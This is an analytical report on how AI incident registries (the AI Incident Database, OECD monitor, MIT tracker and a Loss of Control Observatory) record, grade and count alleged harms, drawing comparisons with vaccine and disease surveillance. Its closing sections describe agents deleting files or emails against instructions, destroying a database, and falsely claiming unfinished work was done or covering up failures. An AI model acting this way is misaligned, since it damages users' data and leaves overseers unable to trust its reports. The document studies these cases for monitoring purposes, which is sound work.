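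Suppose one million older people receive a harmless vaccine, and 4% of people their age die in an ordinary year. About 3,300 of them will die within 30 days of the injection by coincidence (1,000,000 × 0.04 × 30/365). If doctors report one in ten of these deaths, VAERS receives about 330 reports. If a new rule makes them report every death, it receives about 3,300. To detect harm, researchers would have to compare the number of deaths with the number expected without the vaccine.

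A subtler mistake is to infer risk by comparing groups of reports. McCormick (2026), in *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults*, describes a study of VAERS reports of hepatitis, or liver inflammation, in which reports about children were more often serious than those about adults. The study cannot show that children are at greater risk, because it counted any report coded as hepatitis, whether or not a doctor had confirmed it, and had no figures for doses given. People may also report mild hepatitis less often in children.

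Checking the diagnoses would remove some of these problems. *Validation of myocarditis diagnoses in the Swedish patient register* describes how researchers requested the hospital records behind diagnosis codes and applied the Brighton criteria to each patient. Such a review can show how many recorded illnesses were real, but establishing their cause takes a separate study.

Reporting to VAERS may soon change. On 8 October 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced a plan to strengthen research and reporting on vaccine injuries. According to CIDRAP, people will be able to file reports by phone, electronic health records will have to capture adverse events, and HHS has proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. Scott welcomes easier reporting but argues that the payments will raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people are harmed.

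He is probably right about the count, although some of the extra reports would describe real injuries that doctors had been too busy to report. Counts from before and after the payments began would therefore not be directly comparable. Recording which reports were paid for would only partly solve this, because some doctors would have reported the same illness without being paid.

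## The AI Incident Database: a registry of allegations

Like VAERS, the AI Incident Database accepts reports without proof of the cause. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. Because the harm need only be alleged, an incident can enter the database as soon as a newspaper reports it and stay there even if nobody establishes what happened.

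The current rules are in Version 2 of the guide by Atherton and McGregor, dated 1 October 2026.

### The inclusion test

An editor who receives a news story or a court filing asks five questions about it:

1. Does it describe a specific event, or a traceable series of events? A general risk or trend is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
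4. Did the event do harm, or come credibly close to it? Mere annoyance is not enough.
5. Is there enough evidence? One good source for the central facts will do, provided that the editor can describe any remaining doubt without speculating.

For the third question, editors use a but-for test. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and exclude the incident if so. They would leave out a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary faults in access controls caused it, but would include a lawyer's filing of a brief with citations that a chatbot invented. The AI system does not have to be the main cause, and passing the test does not mean that its developer did anything wrong.

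A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because the robot's safeguard worked.

The fifth question sets a minimum standard of evidence, and nothing in the record shows how far an incident exceeds it. Atherton and McGregor do rank sources, preferring a public document such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, then independent journalism, then specialised or local reporting. A first-hand social media post comes last, but it can support an incident if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. Editors use this ranking to choose which source to base a new record on, but they do not store the rank. An incident supported by a court judgment and one supported by a single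 post are therefore the same kind of entry, as if a health department put suspected and confirmed cases in one column.

### Issues and variants

The database also holds "issues", which are alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this class in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) because reports that described a risk but no harmful event were piling up in the review queue. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli forces screen Palestinians. The editors had not accepted these reports as incidents because they knew of no case of the system misidentifying anyone. They could add the reports as issues without first deciding whether the system's mere existence was a harm.

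An issue involves potential harm and an incident involves realised harm. An issue is therefore not a weaker grade of incident, like a suspected case in disease surveillance, and the evidence for it can be the stronger of the two. For example, researchers have shown that slight changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software, which is an issue because nobody has exploited the weakness. An untested claim in a lawsuit that a chatbot injured someone is an incident. In a blog post about the new classes, McGregor and colleagues explained that the choice mostly depends on whether someone alleges that the stricter criteria apply. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on how willing people are to make allegations.

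A "variant" is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because editors could not write a full record for every mistake by a widely used system. If a checkpoint system misidentified 50 people, the database might show one incident with 49 variants, or 50 incidents if the editors thought the differences between the events were important.

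Version 2 also states that a coordinated campaign and a notable event within it can each have their own incident record. If editors now split campaigns more often than they used to, the count will rise after October 2026 even if the amount of harm does not. This would be a smaller version of CDC's change to the definition of AIDS.

### Doubt in titles and notes

Atherton and McGregor give editors a table for choosing the wording of a title, simplified here.

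| What the sources establish | Wording of the title |
|---|---|
| Someone makes a claim, or a lawsuit is pending | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | States the admitted event as fact, with caution about any disputed cause or harm |
| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | States the finding as fact and names the body if useful |
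| The parties settle without an admission | Keeps "alleged" for the wrongdoing |
| People dispute whether AI generated something | Attributes the judgement, as in "Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" |

This is close to a scale of evidence, and an editor who follows it has to judge the evidence every time they write a title. But the record contains only the resulting wording, which can be the same for several rows. A title without a hedge might reflect an admission, a court's finding or an editor's oversight.

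The wording of a title is an unreliable grade of the evidence. In September 2026, the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed two incidents about police officers and licence-plate readers. One title said that a former officer in California had "reportedly" used the readers to track people, although the report below it was a prosecutor's announcement that he had pleaded guilty to misusing confidential police databases for that purpose. The other stated as fact that a lieutenant in Kansas had used the readers to monitor his estranged wife, although the report shown covered only his arrest. The editors may have had good reasons for this wording, since the plea may not have covered the plate readers specifically and other sources may have confirmed the Kansas case. Still, anyone who graded incidents by whether their titles were hedged would have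 ranked the arrest above the guilty plea. Both titles predate Version 2, so newer ones may be more consistent.

Searching for the word "alleged" is even less useful, because the database's fields for the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the harmed parties all begin with it, whatever the evidence. For example, the *Incident 30* page, about robots in a Tesla factory that fell short of a production target, includes the line "Alleged: Tesla developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed Tesla."

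Editors can also explain a doubt in a note. The guide suggests notes for disputed AI involvement and uncertain dates, but they are optional and editors should use them sparingly. The absence of a note therefore doesn't mean the facts are settled.

### What an analyst can query

Anyone can download a snapshot of the database, and the project's README, *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, describes a public interface that lets other software query it. Finding a field with the information needed to answer the question is harder than getting the data.

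| Question | How an analyst could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which incidents in 2025 involved a particular company? | Filter by date and company |
| How many incidents involved chatbots? | Filter by system, though older records often lack this tag |
| In how many did a court or regulator confirm the claim? | Read the titles and reports |
| In how many does the company dispute the claim? | Read the reports and any responses |
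| In how many did later evidence rule out AI? | Compare old snapshots with new ones, then investigate each missing record |

The guide's list of incident fields has no field for status or grade of evidence. The statistics on the Incident 30 page don't include one either. They list the incident's number and date, the number of reports, the editors, and the sets of labels people have applied to it.

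The database has a field for responses to incidents. *Defining an "AI Incident Response"*, another page on the site, defines a response as an official public reply from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. Version 2 uses the term for any concrete action that someone takes because of the incident, including a refund, an apology or a regulator's fine. Filtering for responses would therefore be an unreliable way to find contested incidents, because it would mix companies that accepted blame with companies under investigation, and might miss one that simply denied the claim.

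Incident pages also have a "View History" tool, which could help someone see how a record changed. But an edit history is a poor substitute for a record of evidence grades. If "allegedly" disappears from a title, a court may have ruled on the case, or an editor may just have wanted a shorter title.

An analyst could use the source's web address as a quick, rough guide, for example by counting incidents with a report from a government site. However, prosecutors publish charges as well as convictions on those sites.

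### When later reporting reverses a story

Suppose a video appears to show a politician taking a bribe, and a forensic report concludes that AI generated it. An editor creates an incident record that lists the politician as the harmed party. A month later, the forensic report turns out to be a forgery.

In such a case, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop adding material or to revise the record to reflect the uncertainty. Editors should not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If the sources no longer support any AI involvement, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

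Removing a false record is fair to anyone it wrongly implicated and stops readers from relying on it, but it also destroys useful information about the database. Because Schrag and colleagues had kept the negative cases, they could calculate that only 4% of US SARS cases with a definitive result were real. If an incident registry's editors removed 30 of 1,000 records and kept no list, nobody could later calculate even a minimum error rate.

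Under the guide, a duplicate's old number redirects to the surviving record. The guide sets out no equivalent class for incidents that editors have ruled out. Reclassifying them as issues would make little sense, because an issue is a harm that AI may yet cause, and in the case of the forged report, AI may have had nothing to do with the video.

As with a vaccine reaction, the bribery example also involves two separate doubts, one about whether harm occurred and one about whether AI played a role. The politician's reputation may have suffered whether or not the video was real, so the harm can be certain while the role of AI is not. The database can express both doubts in the wording of a title, but an analyst can't count incidents by either one.

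### Why the counts are hard to interpret

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates unless they have a sensible measure of exposure and explain the gaps in coverage. If one robotaxi company has 20 incidents in 10 million trips and another has five in one million, the second has a quarter as many incidents but two and a half times the rate (five per million trips compared with two). Even this comparison would be unfair if journalists watched one company more closely.

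The guide also warns that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) nevertheless presents the counts as a worldwide series. The word "reported" is accurate, but a reader who sees a rising line could easily miss that word.

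Counts for a company or a type of system can change when editors tidy the records. If the database lists a company under two spellings, with 30 incidents under one and 12 under the other, merging them under the first raises its count to 42, a 40% increase with no new incidents. Version 2 makes such merges a priority, along with replacing vague tags that begin with "Unknown", such as *Unknown generative AI tools*. The guide therefore advises researchers to record the date of the copy they used.

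This kind of change resembles Hubei's late corrections in February 2020, which changed the total for a day that had already passed. It is neither a reclassification nor a new definition of an incident, because the evidence and the inclusion rule stay the same.

### Four editing problems in 2024

Some of the difficulty comes from AI incidents themselves. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) describes four problems that editors have faced.

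Some harms have no clear start or end date. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, but it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care.

Other harms happen repeatedly, and news reports often group several crashes of the same vehicle model without enough detail to separate them, so editors have to record the group. A third difficulty is harm that affects society without an obvious individual victim. One incident concerns a claim that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Polarisation may be a real harm, but it is hard to identify which viewers suffered it.

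The fourth problem is uncertainty about the facts. Paeth and colleagues distinguish unavailable information from unattainable information. A company's logs are unavailable to an editor if the company keeps them private, though they may come out in court, and mandatory reporting could help. If the company never kept logs, or somebody destroyed them, the information is unattainable, and no later investigation or reporting requirement can recover it. This resembles a compatible polio case, where staff missed the chance to collect a good sample.

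In 2024, Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the core editing method "does not explicitly address such uncertainty" and left this to optional sets of labels. Version 2 gives editors detailed advice on wording and notes, but still has no field for the strength of the evidence.

### The "known" and "potential" labels

The database lets separate groups add their own sets of labels, called taxonomies, so they don't have to agree on one classification. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy comes closest to graded evidence. It describes what an AI system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and marks each label as known or potential. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does.

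*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes how an annotator highlights a relevant passage in a report, chooses a label, marks it as known or potential, and writes down the reason. In one example, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The news reports made it obvious that the system's goal was translation but not what the technical cause was, so annotators drew on similar translation failures and expert knowledge to suggest labels such as limited training data.

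In the first 41 incidents labelled, 49% of the labels were known and 51% were potential. By 2024, about a quarter of the database's incidents (188 of roughly 750) had GMF labels. The table shows current figures for some common labels. The last column assumes that no incident has the same label as both known and potential.

| Label | Known | Potential | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional neural network (a common design for image recognition) | 47 | 39 | 86 |
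| Generalisation failure (the system copes badly with unfamiliar situations) | 68 | 24 | 92 |
| Distributional bias (the training data were unrepresentative) | 39 | 25 | 64 |

An analyst can therefore say that 47 of the labelled incidents almost certainly involved a convolutional neural network, and that as many as 86 may have. Editors can also upgrade or downgrade a label when they learn more, just as health agencies reclassify disease cases.

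However, these labels grade claims about the AI system and do not show whether the event happened. A car crash could be labelled with generalisation failure as a known cause even if the manufacturer disputed that its software was in control. The label is only as reliable as the reports' account of the crash.

An older taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, did record whether harm had occurred. Trained annotators marked 41 of the 100 incidents on the *CSETv0* page as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. These figures are probably the best available evidence of how much uncertainty the database contains, although the sample is small and old.

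The same taxonomy's intent field has the value "unclear" for evidence that is contradictory or insufficient. This groups contested claims with unverified ones, so an analyst cannot tell which records need more reporting and which need someone to weigh the existing reports.

Optional labels are also hard to keep up. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents. By September 2026, incident numbers in the database had reached 1,697. MIT now classifies the database's reports with a language model, which is faster.

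### The case for recording allegations

Accepting allegations is reasonable because, for now, outsiders depend largely on what journalists, victims and lawyers make public. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies know the most about their AI failures but have a strong reason not to record them, because the records can become evidence against them in court. Governments could collect the information instead, but it is politically difficult to gather data that might increase the liability of powerful companies.

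A registry that required proof would often wait years for a court's decision and would miss many cases that the parties settled. Because the database accepts a single adequate source, it can warn developers about a new kind of failure soon after it appears. The CDC's decision to postpone RotaShield vaccinations after 15 reports shows how valuable unproven reports can be. McGregor and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that a class which does not presume an incident has occurred could encourage people to disclose first and settle the classification later.

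The editors also lack the means to investigate. Unlike a health department, which can send a sample to a laboratory, this small group can't demand a company's logs. In a January 2026 post about its funding, the AI Incident Database described its budget as tight, although central banks and intergovernmental organisations rely on its data. In November 2025, users transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

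Avoiding judgements about liability is a weaker reason for leaving out a grade. A grade could record that a court made a finding, that a company admitted the event or that nobody independent has checked the claim. These are facts about public documents, and editors already look for them when they word a title. Storing what they find in a field would probably add little work for a new incident. Grading the older records and keeping every grade up to date would take more work. The updates would be necessary because an incident still marked "unverified" two years after a court ruling would mislead people more than one with no grade.

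## The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker: incidents sorted by machine

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of editors, but two other projects use language models for much of the same work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses models to classify which events in news reports count as incidents. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs the AI Incident Tracker, which uses models to label incidents that the AI Incident Database's editors have already accepted. Models can process far more material than a few editors could, but neither project grades the evidence that an event happened.

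### From news articles to a label

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news story gets one of these labels:

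1. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
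3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of its three articles look like hazards, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the 10 existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

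The OECD says in one place that its monitor records about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records about 30. The monitor's total rose from about 18,935 around 10 November 2026 to about 19,533 at the start of December, roughly 28 a day, so the higher figure is probably closer.

The OECD has used this method since November 2024. It labelled earlier events with older machine-learning techniques and is now relabelling them. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 may contain a break in series, and the figures for earlier months may keep changing.

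The labels have also changed since. On the live page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the model's explanations include two more classes, "Complementary Information" (mainly responses and updates to earlier events) and "Beneficial Use". The methodology page still listed only the original three labels on 2 December 2026. A new class can lower the count of incidents and hazards by taking in stories that would otherwise have been labelled as one or the other. Without a published date for the change, outsiders cannot tell where in the series to look for that effect, the same problem they had with China's first two COVID-19 case definitions.

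### What the labels depend on

The OECD does not independently verify the news stories. These examples from early December 2026 show that the label depends little on the state of the evidence.

| Story | State of the evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Parents sue Google, alleging that its Gemini AI harms pupils | Allegations in a new lawsuit | Incident |
| Indiana police arrest a state trooper over misuse of a licence-plate reader | Criminal charges | Incident |
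| OpenAI's models break into a company network in the UK | A test on a simulated network | Incident, in one record with real attacks in Canada |
| An AI lab has supposedly broken RSA-2048 encryption | A rumour, with no evidence of a breach | Hazard |
| Bangladesh's army warns of AI-generated falsehoods about it | False content is circulating, but nobody has confirmed harm | Hazard |

The lawsuit and the encryption rumour are both unverified, but they have different labels because the lawsuit alleges that harm has already happened. The model's explanation for the lawsuit included the phrase "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)", but the caveat did not change the label.

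In the Bangladesh case, however, the model applied the label "hazard" partly because the article did not confirm any harm. A hazard can be a harm that has not happened or one that nobody has confirmed, so an analyst can't safely treat hazards as the monitor's equivalent of suspected cases.

The vote among articles mostly measures how journalists described the event and does little to check the evidence. For example, three outlets will agree with each other if they all repeat the same mistaken press release.

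The monitor also collects articles about an event for only four days, and the model writes the summary and details when the event is first added. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a company disproves a claim after six months, the correction may appear as a new entry while the original stays unchanged. A health department working this way would classify each patient in the first week and open a new record when the laboratory result arrived.

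### Over 300 events in one record

On 29 August 2026, the monitor recorded a news story titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* and labelled it as one incident. According to the summary, people had reported over 300 incidents in July in which AI systems escaped control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully, nearly double June's figure. The total came from another registry, the Loss of Control Observatory, whose method the next section describes.

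Suppose the other registry counts 160 events in June and 300 in July, and newspapers report both totals. The monitor could add one record for each total, so its count would not show the near-doubling. If newspapers ignored the June total, the monitor would go from no records to one. If they discussed the July total for two weeks, it might add several. Any of the 300 events that newspapers had already covered separately could appear in the monitor twice. A chart by record date would put July's events in August.

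The model's explanation also expresses more certainty than its summary. In the summary, incidents "were reported", but according to the explanation the article "clearly describes multiple realized harms" that are "direct and significant". The model's input was a story about somebody else's total, so it could not have checked the events behind that total. It also listed injury to people among the harms, while the record's only harm types are "public interest" and "psychological".

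Other researchers try to keep such stories out of their counts. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built from news in several languages, accepts an article as an event only if it has a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. A story about a monthly total would probably fail this test. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the monitor with the AI Incident Database and a third registry, AIAAIC. It used models to screen the monitor's records again for actual harm, merge duplicates and separate round-up stories from single events. This left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the monitor alone. These filters bring the counts closer to one entry per event, but an unproven allegation can still pass them.

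Allmendinger and colleagues also show that harms can take months to be reported. Among incidents where they knew both dates, the median gap between when the harm began and the date under which a database listed it was 117 days. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was more than 485 days.

### What the common reporting framework would add

The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, using a form set out by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They chose the form's 29 criteria from 88 in four existing frameworks, including the AI Incident Database. Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

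None of the 29 is a grade of evidence or a record of whether anyone has checked the claim. A few come close:

| Criterion | How it could help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting material | A reader can examine the sources | A court judgment and a social media post both fill the field |
| Submitter's relation to the incident | Separates regulators, developers, users and affected people | A regulator may be passing on an unproven complaint |
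| Role of the AI system | Separates a direct cause from, for example, a contributing factor or human error | How certain that role is |
| Steps to reproduce the incident (optional) | Someone else can test the claim | A field for the result of the test |

The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", and even an unverified report could describe a disaster. Sorting reports by severity could therefore put the least reliable ones at the top.

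*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields. One would hold the submitter's email address for follow-up and verification, but again, none would record what the verification found.

The framework lets other organisations adapt the form, so a national authority could add a grade without waiting for the OECD. The OECD also intends to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor. These would be much better evidence than most news stories, but without a field for them, analysts would have to find them one record at a time.

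### How the MIT tracker classifies incidents

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker's original method. The tool ran each incident through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice. In the first pass, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms they described, and assigned a type of risk and a cause. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stored a short reason for every decision.

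The "cause" labels cover only whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The model takes these facts from the reports and does not weigh rival explanations, whereas a WHO committee does when it assesses whether a vaccine caused an illness.

Severity ratings run from 0 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of the data with 30 ratings per incident, covering direct, indirect and "inferred" severity. Inferred ratings assess harm beyond what is recorded as direct or indirect, so an analyst who wants only reported harm should leave them out.

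The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. The accuracy of the labels is less clear. Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The initiative now reports that the tool's labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other, though it still advises readers to treat trends as indicative. A pilot study in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only 10 incident reports. Even if a model labeled nine of 10 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

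Automatic labelling has a large advantage over disease surveillance: if MIT changes its categories, it can run every old incident through the tool again and compare the results. This double coding takes little work, whereas health departments lacked the resources to investigate every positive Lyme test. But a newer model may label the same reports differently even if the categories and evidence have not changed. A trend is therefore most reliable if one version of the model has labelled the whole series.

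### Confidence in a label

The tool also gives each incident a confidence rating, which Mylius says reflects whether the reports contain enough information to classify it reliably. The rating helps identify labels that a person should check, but readers can easily mistake it for the probability that the event happened. One can be high when the other is low, as in these made-up examples.

| Incident | Confidence in the label | Evidence for the event |
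|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit quotes 40 pages of a chatbot's messages, and the company replies that they are forged | High, because the account is detailed | Contested |
| A regulator announces in two sentences that it has fined a bank over a faulty algorithm | Low, because the notice does not describe the fault | Strong |

Filtering for high-confidence incidents would keep the lawsuit and drop the fine. If the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the lawsuit's label has a 95% chance of being right if it did, the record has only a 47.5% chance of correctly describing a real event.

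High agreement between coders has the same limitation. Allmendinger and colleagues compared a model's labels with a human's on 100 incidents and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They instructed the model to use only the material supplied and to count harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported, so two careful coders following these rules will agree even when the story is false.

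In June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) added notes on ambiguities and alternative interpretations to help identify incidents that need further review or investigation. These notes are closer to a record of doubt about the facts, but they don't show whether anyone later resolved the ambiguity.

### Counting with both databases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate trends from such imperfect sources. An analyst first writes a precise question with four parts, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, because a count can rise just because more people use AI.

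Their main example is conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and made a separate estimate from data on chatbot use.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
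| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: estimated events in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | Over 5,000 times |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimate from data on chatbot use | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The very wide range in the second row comes almost entirely from two entries that each cover many events. One uses OpenAI's figure for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, not the number who received a harmful reply. In the monitor, by contrast, most of the 77 entries were duplicates or general stories about the problem.

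For the last row, Mengesha and colleagues combined the number of chatbot users with two figures from OpenAI: the share of users who have such conversations, and how often its models respond badly. They assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. The number of relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%. They classify this as "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing but each use is becoming less harmful. However, their model assigns only a 59% probability to that classification, and a 32% probability to the trend being too uncertain to classify.

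### Overcounting and the lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that both databases overcount some incidents. But they argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even such a database is probably "a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm".

The two measures from the first section show when this is true. If duplicates count as false records, then

number of records ÷ number of real events = sensitivity ÷ positive predictive value

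The number of records is a lower bound only if sensitivity is no higher than positive predictive value, meaning that the registry misses at least as many real events as it adds false ones. This condition almost certainly holds for harmful chatbot conversations, because there are only a few dozen entries, compared with an estimated 4 million conversations.

It could easily fail for rare events that attract a lot of coverage. Suppose 10 fatal robotaxi crashes occur, and a monitor finds nine of them but creates 30 records, so its count is three times the true number. In 2003, the US overcounted SARS cases because its definition was loose.

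Elsewhere in the paper, Mengesha and colleagues make the stronger claim that incident databases supply a "hard lower bound" because true harm can't be less than the harm already recorded. This holds only if the records are distinct, confirmed events, since some allegations may be false. For the chatbot question, a cautious lower bound from the monitor would start with the three individual cases from 2025, rather than the 77 entries, and include only those with strong evidence of the chatbot's role.

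### From totals to trends

Even sound lower bounds reveal little about a trend. If at least 10 events occurred one year and at least 50 the next, the true number could still have fallen from 1,000 to 500.

Mengesha and colleagues argue separately that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method, just as a disease count can track a trend if its sensitivity stays constant. But their own figures suggest that the bias was not stable. The monitor had eight entries for the one case in 2024 and an average of about 26 entries for each of the three cases in 2025, so cases tripled while entries rose almost tenfold. With so few cases, the exact ratios mean little, but an increase in entries per case makes sense. As a subject becomes better known, newspapers publish more follow-ups and general articles, and the monitor's four-day window turns some of them into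 new entries.

Using both databases doesn't solve this, because they probably draw on many of the same news stories. A burst of coverage would raise both counts. The MIT tracker doesn't add independent evidence, since all its incidents come from the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly base their estimate of the trend on chatbot use instead.

The OECD tries to adjust for growing coverage by dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising but their share of AI news was stable, and the monitor's live page now describes the share as falling. The share helps show whether incidents are growing faster than AI news in general, but it does not measure risk. If incidents rise 50%, from 300 to 450, while AI news events double from 30,000 to 60,000, the share falls from 1% to 0.75%.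 A wave of stories about company stock prices alone could cause that fall. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly presents its results as patterns in media coverage.

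## The Loss of Control Observatory: a score for evidence and a rising count

The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for screenshots and chat logs that users post, whereas the OECD monitor and the MIT tracker depend on events that journalists or editors have already noticed. A language model scores each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, so the observatory comes closer than the other two projects to a graded case definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

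The observatory looks for scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines this as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's user or developer intended. Many cases involve agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent might delete files against instructions or report that it has finished work it never started. Such events rarely make the news, so registries based on news stories miss most of them.

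### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

A "scheming-related" incident needs only one half of the definition. An agent that openly ignores an instruction counts, and so does one that hides what it is doing. The observatory finds these incidents in four steps:

1. Software collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "sabotage" or "yikes"), and include an image or a link to a shared chat.
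2. A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant. Its instructions are to keep anything borderline.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, reads the text and images and scores each remaining post.
4. Software takes the posts that score at least 5, leaves out those about experiments, and merges posts about the same event.

The table shows the results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

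| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring at least 5 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

Merging matters because a few incidents attract many posts. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails in bulk, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

There are also mistakes in the merging. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents. By their own descriptions, one post is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another is a follow-up to a second incident on the list, and a third is a round-up of mistakes by several agents, so there seem to be only two incidents. The database deletion also looks like one the press covered in July 2025, three months before the data begin. The observatory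 dates incidents by when people posted about them, so an old event can appear as a new one.

Three extra incidents make little difference to a total of 698. But these five posts had already been through an extra review, which covered only groups of three or more posts. The paper calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it, so a person may not have checked every group.

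### What the score measures

The rubric bases the score on the "overall strength and credibility of the evidence" that scheming-related behaviour occurred, but in practice the levels also depend on how serious the behaviour was. The table simplifies the levels.

| Score | Evidence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A claim with nothing to support it | Any |
| 3 | Some evidence | Ambiguous, and an ordinary error is at least as likely |
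| 4 | Incomplete evidence or unclear context | Unusual, but other explanations remain plausible |
| 5 | Clear evidence, though perhaps partial or of doubtful credibility | Probably scheming-related, though perhaps minor |
| 6 | Strong and credible | Clearly scheming-related, but limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable | Misaligned over several steps, or notably covert |
| 8 | As for 7 | More severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
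| 9 | Unambiguous | Serious, strategic and covert |

The lower half of the scale mostly measures evidence, and the top mostly measures seriousness. A minor breach cannot score more than 6, however well it is documented. A score of 5 can mean partial evidence, minor behaviour or a post that is not fully credible, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

Under the rubric, a post with a complete log of an agent editing one file that the user had told it to leave alone would probably score 6. A cropped screenshot in which an agent seems to spend hours covering up a failed task would probably score 5. The screenshot is weaker evidence of more worrying behavior, and with a complete log it might score 8.

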